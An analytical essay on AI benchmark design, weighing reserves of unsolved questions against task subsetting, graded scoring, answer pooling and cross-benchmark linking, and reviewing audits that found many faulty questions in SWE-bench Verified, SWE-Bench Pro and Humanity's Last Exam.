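Neither method is designed to maintain headroom, but neither removes a question because models failed it. If unsolved questions resemble the rest in content, the subset should contain about the same proportion of them as the full set. A method that aims for broad coverage can still drop unsolved questions if it measures coverage with scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) chooses whole benchmarks by how well their scores predict scores on others. The selections still worked on later models, but a benchmark on which every current model scores zero could not be chosen, because its scores don't correlate with those on any other benchmark.

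Adaptive testing gives different models different questions. After each answer, the evaluator updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that estimate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) takes this approach, and there the most informative question is one whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability. A weak model would never be given the unsolved questions, while a strong one would get them after doing well on the others. This would avoid most of the computation needed to run the reserve of unsolved questions, but the evaluator has to know how difficult each question is, and for unsolved questions that estimate comes mostly from the prior. Running the reserve only on models that do well on the active questions avoids having to estimate the difficulty of the unsolved ones.

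### Ndzomga's test on eight agent benchmarks

The most direct evidence for leaving out hard questions comes from tests of AI agents, which are expensive because agents work through many steps and use tools. Ndzomga put the total cost of 242 agent runs at about $46,000. The median run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and one run on GAIA, which tests general assistants, cost $2,829.

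Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. At the edges of that range, p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solved a task, is still 84% of its maximum. Ndzomga tested this on eight benchmarks, in areas including software, web browsing, customer service and research code. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had results for 101 agents on 89 tasks, with five attempts at each task. The other seven had between 13 and 38 agents each.

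To test the rule, Ndzomga held back some agents, chose tasks using only the others' results, and checked how well the held-back agents' performance on those tasks reproduced the full ranking. The held-back group was either a single agent, a random fifth of the agents, or every agent that used a particular scaffold (the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries). In another version, Ndzomga added the agents in order of submission date. This check is stricter than the one reported for MADQA because the held-back agents did not influence the choice of tasks.

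Ndzomga compared the mid-range rule with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. The "greedy" method in the table repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of full scores. Stratified sampling draws evenly from ten levels of difficulty.

| Tasks chosen | Mean Spearman's ρ reported | Mean without SciCode |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range (30–70%) | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| Easiest | 0.894 | 0.916 |
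| Stratified by difficulty | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Greedy | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| Random | 0.816 | 0.885 |

The hardest tasks alone did far worse, with a mean of 0.638. This is a poor guide to how much a reserve would harm a benchmark, because nobody proposes a benchmark made up only of questions that nearly all models fail. The stratified sample is a closer comparison because it includes some very hard tasks alongside easier ones, as a test with a one-fifth reserve does.

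SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, has only four tasks in the 30–70% range, so every method had to work with about four tasks and ranked agents poorly. Ndzomga's breakdown by benchmark gives no stratified result for SciCode, so the second column of averages excludes it for every method. Excluding it widens the gap between mid-range and stratified tasks from 0.035 to 0.059. It also moves random sampling from well behind stratified sampling, in Ndzomga's reported averages, to slightly ahead.

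The gap varies a lot between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most data, mid-range tasks scored 0.980 and stratified ones 0.979. On CoreBench Hard, where each method chose only 14 tasks, the scores were 0.901 and 0.741. Including hard tasks therefore seems to hurt most when the test is very short, although Online Mind2Web also had a gap of 0.12 with 86 tasks.

Even the stratified result probably overstates how much a reserve harms the ranking. A stratified sample gives up mid-range places to both very easy and very hard tasks, and it picks at random within each level, whereas MADQA picks the active questions that best separate models. Ndzomga attributes the damage from hard tasks to noise, which makes sense for a task that one or two agents solve, perhaps by luck. A task that no agent solves adds no noise to the ranking, though it does take the place of a more useful task.

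Another of Ndzomga's checks comes closer to measuring how today's ranking would change without a reserve. Dropping every task with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% removed about 30% of the tasks, and the ranking on the remaining tasks had a correlation of about 0.98 with the ranking on the full benchmark. MADQA uses the same 10% cutoff to fill its pool. Benchmark operators who only want to rank current agents can therefore drop the hardest and easiest tasks with very little effect on the ranking.

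Using the narrower 30–70% range cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the seven benchmarks other than SciCode. For the six with cost data, this would save about $447 of the roughly $720 it costs to run a typical agent.

Ndzomga recommends using these subsets only for rankings, because they predict scores much less reliably. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, confirmed this weakness in predicting scores on ten agent benchmarks. They adapted the rule to select up to a fifth of each benchmark's tasks, choosing those with pass rates closest to 50%, and used an agent's success rate on those tasks to estimate its full score. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling was significantly better across the ten benchmarks. A mid-range subset alone therefore can't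 show how much headroom a benchmark has left.

The rule also needs enough mid-range tasks to choose from, and a new benchmark built to be very hard may have almost none. Ndzomga advises against using the rule if fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall in the range, even after the range is widened somewhat. For those benchmarks, someone has to keep running the hard tasks until agents begin to solve them.

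### When stronger models arrive

Suppose a designer picks questions that models with an ability of 0 answer correctly 30% to 70% of the time. In the Rasch model, these questions have difficulties between −0.85 and 0.85. A later model with an ability of 3 would answer the hardest correctly 90% of the time and the easiest 98% of the time, so the information from each question would fall from at least 0.21 to less than 0.1. Questions with a difficulty near 3 would now be the most informative, but the designer would have left them out because the earlier models answered them correctly only about 5% of the time.

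In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how well 11 methods for estimating full scores work on stronger models. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models, and let each method use a new model's results on 50 questions. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of the models. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and estimated the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error for some of the methods, in percentage points.

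| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The last method starts with the plain average on the random questions and adjusts it using predicted results on the rest of the benchmark. It was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the number of questions rose to 200.

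These results are weaker evidence against selection than the paper's title suggests. The largest errors come from regressions, which are fitted to weak models' subset and full scores and then used to predict strong models' full scores. These predictions fail even when the questions are chosen at random. The effect of selecting questions is easier to see in the Anchor Points weighted average, which had an error one point higher than random sampling on the stronger models. Zhang and colleagues also measured errors in scores, whereas Ndzomga claims only that selection preserves rankings.

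Bowyer and colleagues chose a tenth of the questions in each of seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, using 30 models from the weaker half, and tested the subsets on the top 30% of models. The typical error of their own method, which favours medium-difficulty questions, rose from 1.9 points on similar models to 11.4 on stronger ones. The error of a plain average over random questions rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. The random average also ranked the strong models better than every other method they tried except Zhang and colleagues' corrected average.

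This is the best evidence that choosing questions based on old models' results can spoil the ranking of new ones. It may not apply to Ndzomga's rule, because Bowyer and colleagues ranked models by regression predictions and Ndzomga's rule can use the plain average on the selected tasks. Still, a random sample has the advantage of keeping headroom for stronger models. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions are unsolved, about a fifth of a random sample will be too.

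Ndzomga's own test over time was more encouraging. On Terminal-Bench, 51 agents joined the leaderboard in the three and a half months after its launch. Mid-range tasks chosen using earlier agents' results produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.975 with the full ranking. But the period was short, and agents improved fairly gradually during it. Ndzomga concedes that the selection became worse over time, and that a large jump in capability can invalidate it and require a full run.

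Ndzomga therefore recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting tasks again if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That check could miss the problem, since the correlation can stay high while the best agents are tied. More importantly, a full run helps only if the benchmark still contains tasks that are hard for the new agents. Ndzomga would leave unsolved tasks out of routine testing but keep them in the benchmark, so the proposal also relies on something like a reserve. Ndzomga and MADQA's designers now differ only on whether every model should attempt those tasks and whether the tasks should count towards the headline score.

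### The price of a reserve on 500 questions

An invented example shows what a reserve costs when every model runs it. Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 questions and must decide whether to make all of them active or to use 100 as a reserve. Treat each answer as independent. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n questions of the same kind, the difference in standard errors is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √{ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n }

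At first, the two models score 60% and 65% on active questions and zero on the reserve. With 500 active questions, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.0306, so z is 1.64. With 400 active questions and 100 in reserve, the standard error rises to 0.0342 and z falls to 1.46. The reserve adds neither correct answers nor variation, so it only takes away 100 useful questions.

Two later models score 97% and 98% on active questions, and 20% and 30% on the reserve. With 500 active questions, z is only 1.01. On the test with a reserve, the better model can expect to lead by 4 questions among the 400 active ones and by 10 in the reserve. The variance of that lead, counted in questions, is 19.5 from the active part and 37 from the reserve, so

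z = 14 / √56.5 = 1.86

| | Standard errors, first pair | Weaker model scores higher | Standard errors, later pair | Weaker model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 active questions | 1.64 | 5% | 1.01 | 16% |
| 400 active, 100 reserved | 1.46 | 7% | 1.86 | 3% |

In this example, the reserve makes the first comparison slightly worse and the later one much better. Whatever the models' exact scores on the other questions, giving a fifth of the places to the reserve reduces z in the first comparison by about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.894), as long as every model scores zero on the reserve. Real models tend to fail many of the same questions, which would change the standard errors but not the proportional loss.

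The later gain depends much more on the assumptions. If one later model scores 20% on the reserve, the other must score at least about 23.4% for the test with a reserve to separate them as well as 500 active questions would. With a smaller lead, the reserve adds more noise than signal to the total score. If all 100 reserved questions are faulty, both models score zero on them and z is 0.91, slightly lower than with no reserve.

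The cost can matter more than the lost precision. Ndzomga found a median price of $3.26 per task for SWE-bench Verified, so running 100 reserved tasks would cost $326 for an agent at the median and $3,200 for the most expensive agent, at $32 per task. A laboratory testing one new flagship model could easily justify that, but a leaderboard that tests dozens of agents, most of them far from the top, probably could not.

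## The case for changing the scoring or replacing the questions

MADQA's designers and Ndzomga disagree about which questions a model should attempt. Other researchers think how answers are scored matters more, and would give extra credit for better solutions so that a task can still distinguish between models after they all pass it. Another group would make the questions harder or replace them, then use statistics to put old and new scores on one scale. Either approach would make a reserve of unsolved questions unnecessary if it worked on every benchmark.

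### Ties with headroom left

A benchmark can have headroom left and still fail to rank the best models, as the tied agents on SWE-bench Verified show. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points, and Dong and colleagues could sort them into three tiers, groups of agents that the scores can't separate. Two years later, the top ten formed a single tier, with at most 1.4 points between adjacent ranks.

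The statistical test behind these tiers would detect a 6.3-point gap about four times out of five. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a 1.4-point gap as reliably would take about 20 times as many tasks of the same kind, or roughly 10,000.

Dong and colleagues attribute the ties partly to pass/fail scoring, which gives little information about each attempt. An agent that far outperforms the reference solution gets the same score as one that barely passes.

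### Credit for beating the reference

Dong and colleagues' main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the highest score and no single answer is correct. The official scoring averages performance across the contests and separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with a pass for matching the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, but the pass-or-fail scores did not show by how much.

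The obvious fix is to raise the pass mark. A test of this fix compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones. The last column of the table shows how well each ranking of the later models agreed with their contest ratings.

| Scoring rule | Earlier models with zero on every task | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Kendall's τ with contest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
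| Pass for matching the median human | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Pass for matching the contest winner | 89% | 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Pass mark that best separates earlier models | 0% | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Partial credit, up to the median human | 0% | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Graded credit, including above the median human | 0% | 2 | 3 | 0.94 |

Requiring models to match the winner separates some of the later models, but 41 of the 46 earlier ones then score zero on every task, so for them the whole benchmark is a reserve of unsolved tasks. The lower pass mark that suits the earlier models leaves the later ones with tied scores. Raising a pass mark therefore shifts the range of ability in which a benchmark can separate models, but doesn't widen it.

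Graded credit was the only rule in the table that separated the top models in both groups. With only 40 tasks, though, the number of tiers is uncertain, and Dong and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two among the later top ten. It is therefore unclear whether graded credit separates the newest models any better than the contest-winner mark does, but it has the clear advantage of also separating the older ones. The score doesn't need to be continuous, since six pass marks per task gave the same number of tiers.

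### The clipped log-ratio score

The graded score compares an agent's result with a baseline and a reference solution. Take a task in which an agent must speed up a slow database query. Write J for the agent's speed, J₀ for the speed of the original query and J₁ for the speed of the reference solution. If the new query still returns the right results, the score is

s = min{ 3, max[ 0, log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀) ] }

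If it returns the wrong results, the score is 0, however fast it runs.

Suppose the original query takes 16 seconds and the reference solution takes 4, a fourfold speedup. The table compares this score with a pass mark set at the reference solution and with a linear score, (J − J₀) / (J₁ − J₀).

| Running time | Speedup | Pass/fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 s | 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
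| 8 s | 2× | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 s | 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 s | 8× | 1 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 s | 16× | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.16 s | 100× | 1 | 33 | 3 |

On the log-ratio score, every doubling of speed adds 0.5 until the score reaches its limit of 3. On the linear score, going from 8× to 16× adds eight times as much as going from 1× to 2×, so a few tasks with very large improvements can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

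Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it must be a function f of the ratio J/J₀. And if an agent makes one improvement by a factor x and another by a factor y, the credit should add up:

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by log(J₁/J₀) gives the reference solution a score of 1.

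The limit of 3 is a convention that guards against weak reference solutions. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of making real software run faster, one reference solution is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, an agent that doubled the speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. Dong and colleagues would exclude tasks like this one. Because of the limit, graded credit still has a ceiling, at a 64-fold speedup in the example above, but only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reached the limit.

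Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also recommends optimisation tasks, because models can keep improving on them after they match people. A designer can compare the speed of two programs without knowing the fastest possible program, if there is one.

### Tasks with no quantity to grade

Graded credit requires a measure of more than whether the answer is right, and many tasks don't have one. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, the automatic tests for 18 of the 89 tasks compare a number, such as running time, with a threshold. The tests for the other 71 check for a particular end state or something else that gives no number to grade.

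Dong and colleagues found no suitable tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified (desktop computer use) and 20 from τ²-bench (customer service). With samples that small, up to 10–15% of the tasks in each benchmark could be suitable. A designer could rewrite the unsuitable tasks so that they are scored on a quantity, for example by asking an agent to speed up a program instead of fixing a bug, but that would test a different skill. MADQA has the same limitation, because once a system has found, for example, Minnesota's total excess permit revenue and cited the right pages, it can't give a more correct answer.

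When a task has a measurable quantity, recording it takes little money or effort. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each, for about $115, and adding the measurement took one or two lines of code per task. Three of the models tied under pass/fail marking. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9×, compared with 1.3× for the other two.

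The gain in ranking was smaller. Over the 13 tasks, graded credit separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail marking. The additional separation was borderline, and it disappeared in a comparison of only the runs that had passed.

Graded credit also had mixed results on other benchmarks. On AlgoTune, which asks models to speed up numerical programs, it raised the number of tiers in the top ten from two to three. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it lowered the number from four under pass/fail marking to three. On a set of software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human reference, so extra credit for beating it could make little difference. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that graded credit works better than a higher pass mark comes mainly from ALE-Bench.

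Graded credit separates models on tasks they have already passed, so it doesn't replace a reserve, which keeps tasks they can't yet pass. If no model can produce a valid solution to a task, they all score zero with or without graded credit.

### Pooling the answers to old questions

Multiple-choice questions usually have no quantity to grade either, but *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes answer pooling, a way to make them harder without writing new ones. For example, five questions about the same passage might each have four options. Normally, a model can answer a question by ruling out the three wrong options. With answer pooling, it gets all 20 options in one list and must assign a different one to each question.

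This makes guessing nearly hopeless. The chance of guessing all five answers is 1 in 1,024 in the ordinary format. With a pool of M options for N questions, it is

(M − N)! / M! = 15! / 20!

or about 1 in 1.9 million.

Across eight benchmarks and 18 models, every model scored lower with pooled answers. Longer prompts don't seem to be the reason, because when the researchers filled the pool with unrelated options, all the text models did at least as well as in the ordinary format on QuALITY, a test about long passages.

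Pooling lowers weak models' scores far more than strong models'. On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, which adds about 3 points of headroom. The best model lost 7.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 1 point on MMLU-Pro. Pooling doesn't lower the score of a model that can identify every correct answer, so it adds no headroom once the best models can do that.

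The paper also reports how often a model gets a whole group of questions right. On QuALITY, the best model got 68% of groups completely right in the pooled format and 79% in the ordinary format. The 79% is about what one would expect from a model that gets each of five questions right 95.5% of the time (0.955⁵ ≈ 0.79). Most of the apparent extra headroom, the fall from 95.5% to 68%, therefore comes from counting groups instead of questions, which lowers the score without revealing anything new about the model.

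Larger groups have a similar effect. When the group size rose from three questions to six, Qwen3-32B's score on whole groups fell from 35% to 9%, while its score on individual questions fell only from 70% to 64%.

Pooling can also create faulty questions, because a wrong answer to one question may be a correct answer to another. The researchers had three models look for such answers and flagged a question if two of them found one. Even a valid pooled test starts a new series of scores and can change the rankings considerably. The two formats had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.97 on the main text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on those with images or video.

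### What new versions do to a series

Most developers instead move on to new benchmarks or new versions, which makes it hard to follow their progress. Dong and colleagues read 57 model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, for flagship models from seven laboratories between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of the agentic results in a card could be compared with those for the laboratory's previous flagship, because the benchmark, version, choice of tasks and surrounding software all had to match. No flagship card has included a SWE-bench Verified result since April 2026.

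Developers abandon tests when models saturate them, and also when the questions leak into training data. Regular refreshes, like LiveBench's, help with leaks, but they add little headroom if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. If the new questions are harder, scores from before and after the refresh can't be compared directly.

METR had to deal with this when it revised its measure of AI agents' "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new version has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The revision made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

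METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. Time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old version, and every 131 days on the new one. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

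METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, and the two trends don't cover exactly the same models, so the change may be partly chance. But someone who compared the two headline figures without knowing about the revision could have concluded that AI progress had sped up.

The revision didn't last long either. METR warned at the time that the latest models already failed relatively few of the new tasks, and by August Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the time-horizon measure as saturated.

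### Linking tests through shared models

An evaluator can put two tests on one scale if some models have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a version of item response theory that uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the expected score p satisfies

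ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = α(C − D)

As in the Rasch model, the expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

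If we set the old test's difficulty to 0 and, for now, both slopes to 1, A's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0, and B's 88% gives it 2. B's 27% on the new test means its capability is 1 below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. C's 73% on the new test means its capability is 1 above that difficulty, or 4.

A and C are now on the same scale, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the old test and A would score 5% on the new one. This comparison didn't require reserving unsolved questions on either test or running A again.

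All of this depends on B. Without it, an evaluator could add any number to both C's capability and the new test's difficulty, and the predicted scores on the new test would stay the same. The distance between A and C would therefore be unknown.

Even with B as a shared model, the slope of the new test is a guess. A slope of 0.5 fits the same scores equally well, but it puts the test's difficulty at 4 and C's capability at 6. A second shared model with a different capability could determine the slope.

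The shared models also need scores away from the ceiling and floor. If B had scored 98% on the old test, its capability would be 3.9, and at 99% it would be 4.6. A one-point error there would shift every model on the new test by 0.7. Near 50%, the same error would shift them by only 0.04.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models to link 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of this work, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale has no maximum and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

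The resulting series covers a longer period than most single benchmarks could. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 points and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Scores for older models are less certain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 for GPT-4.

### The reply from defenders of a reserve

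Designers who favour a reserve can argue first that replacing questions takes time and money. Epoch AI acknowledges that the new kinds of benchmark it recommends take more of both to build. Writing the tasks is only part of the work. According to Dong and colleagues, OSWorld's makers reported spending twice as much effort per task on the automatic marking as on the task itself. METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A reserve needs the same careful work on each question, but its designers can do that work once and avoid the interruption of a new version.

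A wide range of difficulty also makes a test last longer. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is as difficult as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but has a much shallower slope, so a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models keep gaining 14 points a year, that rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Adding a reserve of valid, harder questions to a test of mostly medium ones would usually make the slope shallower.

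Linking also depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If most of the models scored on both an old general test and a new coding test were Claude models, the new test would look easier than it is for other companies' models.

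The assumption has worked fairly well so far because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but Epoch AI considers it an open question why they do. Companies may be training their models separately on each subject. If they stopped training for some subjects, a single scale could become much less accurate.

A model's index value can also change without any new results for that model, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together and new data can slightly shift old values. On a fixed test, old scores change only if someone corrects the marking. Ho and colleagues tried using their scale to detect when AI progress speeds up, but on simulated data with no speed-up, their method reported one 38% of the time on average. A fixed test would also give some false alarms, but not because of errors in linking.

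These objections are strongest when few models have been run on both tests, a problem benchmark operators can partly prevent. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, then linked the halves by re-running only three agents. Their method's accuracy came within 1 to 3 points of re-running every old model. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful for linking tests, because their developers can't withdraw the copies people already have.

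A reserve can also make it easier to link the old test to the new one. If the old test saturates before the new one is ready, the best models will all score near its ceiling, and their scores will be little help in estimating how much the tests differ in difficulty. With a reserve of valid questions that these models are starting to answer, the old test would still produce useful scores while they take the new one.

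## Are unsolved questions hard or faulty?

Reserving unsolved questions helps only if a better model could answer them and get credit, and a score of zero doesn't show whether it could. Auditors of several prominent benchmarks have found that many of the questions models failed were faulty. MADQA fared much better, largely because its questions are unusually easy to check.

### Why faults collect among unsolved questions

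Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions, and 100 of them (5%) are faulty and never solved by any model. The other 1,900 are sound, and models solve more of them as they improve.

| Sound questions still unsolved | Faulty questions | All unsolved questions | Faulty share of the unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 (20% of the sound ones) | 100 | 480 | 21% |
| 95 (5%) | 100 | 195 | 51% |
| 19 (1%) | 100 | 119 | 84% |

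If a share e of the benchmark is faulty, and models have yet to solve a share u of the sound questions, the faulty share of the unsolved questions is

e / [ e + (1 − e)u ]

The benchmark's overall error rate is 5% in every row, but in the last row less than 1 of the 6 percentage points of apparent headroom is real. The reserve is therefore least reliable when the rest of the benchmark is nearly saturated, which is also when people depend on it most.

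In practice, a model can pass a faulty question by guessing what a badly written test requires, by remembering the answer from its training data, or by making the same mistake as the question's author. Some faults, such as a test that accepts incomplete work, make a question easier, and those questions end up among the solved ones. Both effects make the faulty share of the unsolved questions lower than the formula predicts.

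### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. A model gets the report and the code, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI used their reviews to pick the 500.

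The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

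In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the fix that the description didn't specify. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. The remaining 7 had other problems.

One task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description. If a model writes a good fix without a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking what the fix does.

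The 59.4% flawed share is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks. Their tests are unlikely to be too strict, since o3 passed them consistently. The 138 tasks were also not strictly a reserve of unsolved questions, because o3 solved some of them in some runs. The flawed share may well be higher among tasks it never solved.

The ten leading agents that Dong and colleagues studied passed at least 35 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed. Between them, the agents solved 91% of all the tasks, or about 455, and only 418 are free of those flaws. A score of 83.6% would be the maximum only if all the flawed tasks were impossible.

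Memory probably accounts for some of these successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a remark that the parameter had probably appeared in a later version of the software. A success on a reserved question is therefore weak evidence that the question was sound, unless the designers can rule out that the model had seen the answer.

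OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 it published an audit of that one too, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

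| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers examined each task | 249 | 34.1% |

The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a vague description from one whose gaps a competent programmer could fill by reading that code. The engineers had to form their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

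Not all of that 30% is false headroom, because some of the tasks have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, both counts fall to roughly a quarter of the benchmark. However, the detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the counts leave out any faults that the filter missed among the other 445.

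OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure, so it gains when a model's failure is attributed to the benchmark. But it had curated SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits also exposed its own mistakes. Anyone can check the Pylint example without trusting OpenAI by comparing the description with the tests.

### Expert audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions, and contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. That rule raises the proportion of faulty questions before anyone takes the finished test. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. If the contributor's answer had been wrong in 3% of the attempts, and no model had matched a wrong answer, about 16% of the answers sent to reviewers would have been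 wrong.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify every solution. Critics soon found mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used people and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

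The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, replied in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They report that when several reviewers examined each question in a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive fact that the others had missed, such as a result in a decades-old paper. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, which a literature search won't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

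The exam's makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, which they say is in line with other well-known benchmarks. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, fixed or removed questions with similar problems, and repeated the exercise on another 200.

Their point about single reviewers is good, and 29% is probably too high. But 15.4% would still be a serious problem for a reserve. If all of those questions were faulty and unsolvable, about 65% of the unsolved questions would be faulty once models had solved 90% of the sound ones.

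The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It combined reviews by outside experts, eight attempts per question by several models, and a final decision by the team's own specialists. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

The figure of 1,143 overstates the number of faults that affected scores, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in marking. The models' results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 percentage points on text questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 9.95 points on all text questions. The changed questions must therefore make up about 26% of the text questions (9.95 / 38.0), and the results of four other models imply the same share.

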